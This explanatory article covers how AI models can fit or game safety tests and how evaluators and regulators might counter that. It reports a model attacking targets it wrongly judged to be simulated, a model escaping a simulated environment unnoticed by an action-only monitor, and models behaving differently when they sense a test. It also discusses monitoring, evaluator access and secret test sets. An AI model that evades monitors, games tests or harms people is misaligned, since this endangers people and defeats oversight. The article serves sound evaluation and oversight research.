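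Bad behaviour in a test is much easier to interpret. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it believes the situation is simulated.

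None of this shows that Anthropic trained a model to recognise or please a government tester. Cheema quotes the company's instructions to Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested. More capable models may simply be better at noticing that a scenario looks artificial. But safety tuning could make the problem worse if most of its examples resemble official tests, because a model might learn to be careful mainly in similar situations.

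### Making a test harder to fit

Testers can write new questions for each assessment and keep them secret. This deals directly with the question-bank problem, but experts have to keep writing questions, and scores from different years become harder to compare. Outsiders also can't check whether the questions are any good, so a company that fails because of a badly written one may never find out.

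Testing the raw model, without its filters, prevents a developer from passing with a filter alone, but a model tuned on the test questions can still pass because the tuning is in its weights. Testers also need strong security, because they are given a very valuable model. If they run it on their own computers, the developer doesn't see the questions they ask.

Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal activity to detect awareness of being tested that does not show in what the model writes. With this access, evaluators could also suppress that awareness and see whether the model's behaviour changes, as testers did with Mythos Preview. However, suppressing one idea in a model may disturb others, so a change in behaviour needs careful interpretation.

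Training records can reveal things that no test of the finished model would. In Google's run, someone testing only the final model would have seen fairly tidy reasoning, but the records would have shown that a penalty had been applied to it during training. An inspector could also search the tuning data for official questions and count how many versions the company tested before choosing one. The search would easily find exact copies but not rewritten questions, and the inspector would need access to both the secret test and the company's private data.

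At least one developer already checks for this itself. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview covers monitoring training data and the risk of "Goodharting". The name comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further and proposes that evaluators work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) would have them verify, among other claims, that training did not reward a model for subverting its developers. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the proposal. Evaluators who spend months alongside a company's staff may also become reluctant to criticise them.

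Outside reviewers have often had far less access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future. But reviewers who see only a developer's report can't tell whether the developer fitted its model to a test unless the report mentions it.

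Checking a model after release is like measuring a car's emissions on the road. The Institute for Security and Technology wants the emphasis to shift towards releasing models in stages, monitoring live use, handling incidents and regularly renewing a model's authorisation. Developers can't easily train a model just to pass these checks, because the checks cover whatever people actually ask it. But some harm may happen before anyone notices, and somebody has to examine private conversations. If a model's weights are public, nobody can monitor or recall every copy.

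Monitoring may also be getting less reliable, a central concern of *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). According to ifeng's account of the paper's results, when testers told Mythos 5.2 to escape from a weakly protected simulated environment, 45 percent of its attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with below 15 percent for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of episodes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all episodes. The monitor still caught nearly all escapes that required the most complex actions.

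### What to tell developers

Keeping a test secret makes it harder to train a model just to pass it, but also leaves an honest developer without a clear target. The developer may then tune its model for the wrong problem or train it to refuse too much, as Liu and colleagues suggested about Chinese companies.

Schools deal with this by publishing the syllabus and keeping the exam paper secret. A regulator could publish the risks it tests for, the pass marks and some sample questions, and draw the real questions from a much wider range. Developers would then know what to train for, and the easiest way to pass would be to train broadly. The American framework is unpublished, so outsiders can see neither its testing criteria nor its questions.

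Testers also need to be careful about what they reveal after a model fails a test. A list of the exact prompts that succeeded is the most useful thing they can give a developer, as OpenAI and Anthropic found when they repaired their filters. But those prompts then can't show whether the repair works more widely. Testers could divide their prompts in advance, give the developer one part in full and never reveal the other. If a model then improved by 20 points on the revealed prompts and by 18 on the hidden ones, the developer would have fixed most of the underlying problem. A gain of only 3 points on the hidden prompts would mean that the developer had mostly fitted the repair to the test. This approach requires testers to have more prompts and developers to repair some weaknesses without seeing every example.

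Publishing a test's details does less damage when the test closely resembles what the regulator cares about, as the FDA's test of heart risk did. AI testers can make their tests closer to real use by giving models long, realistic tasks instead of short questions, but realism can be dangerous, as AISI's hacking tests on the real internet showed. A convincing imitation of the internet would have protected the people Mythos 5 attacked, but it would have been expensive to build, and newer models might still have recognised it as a test.
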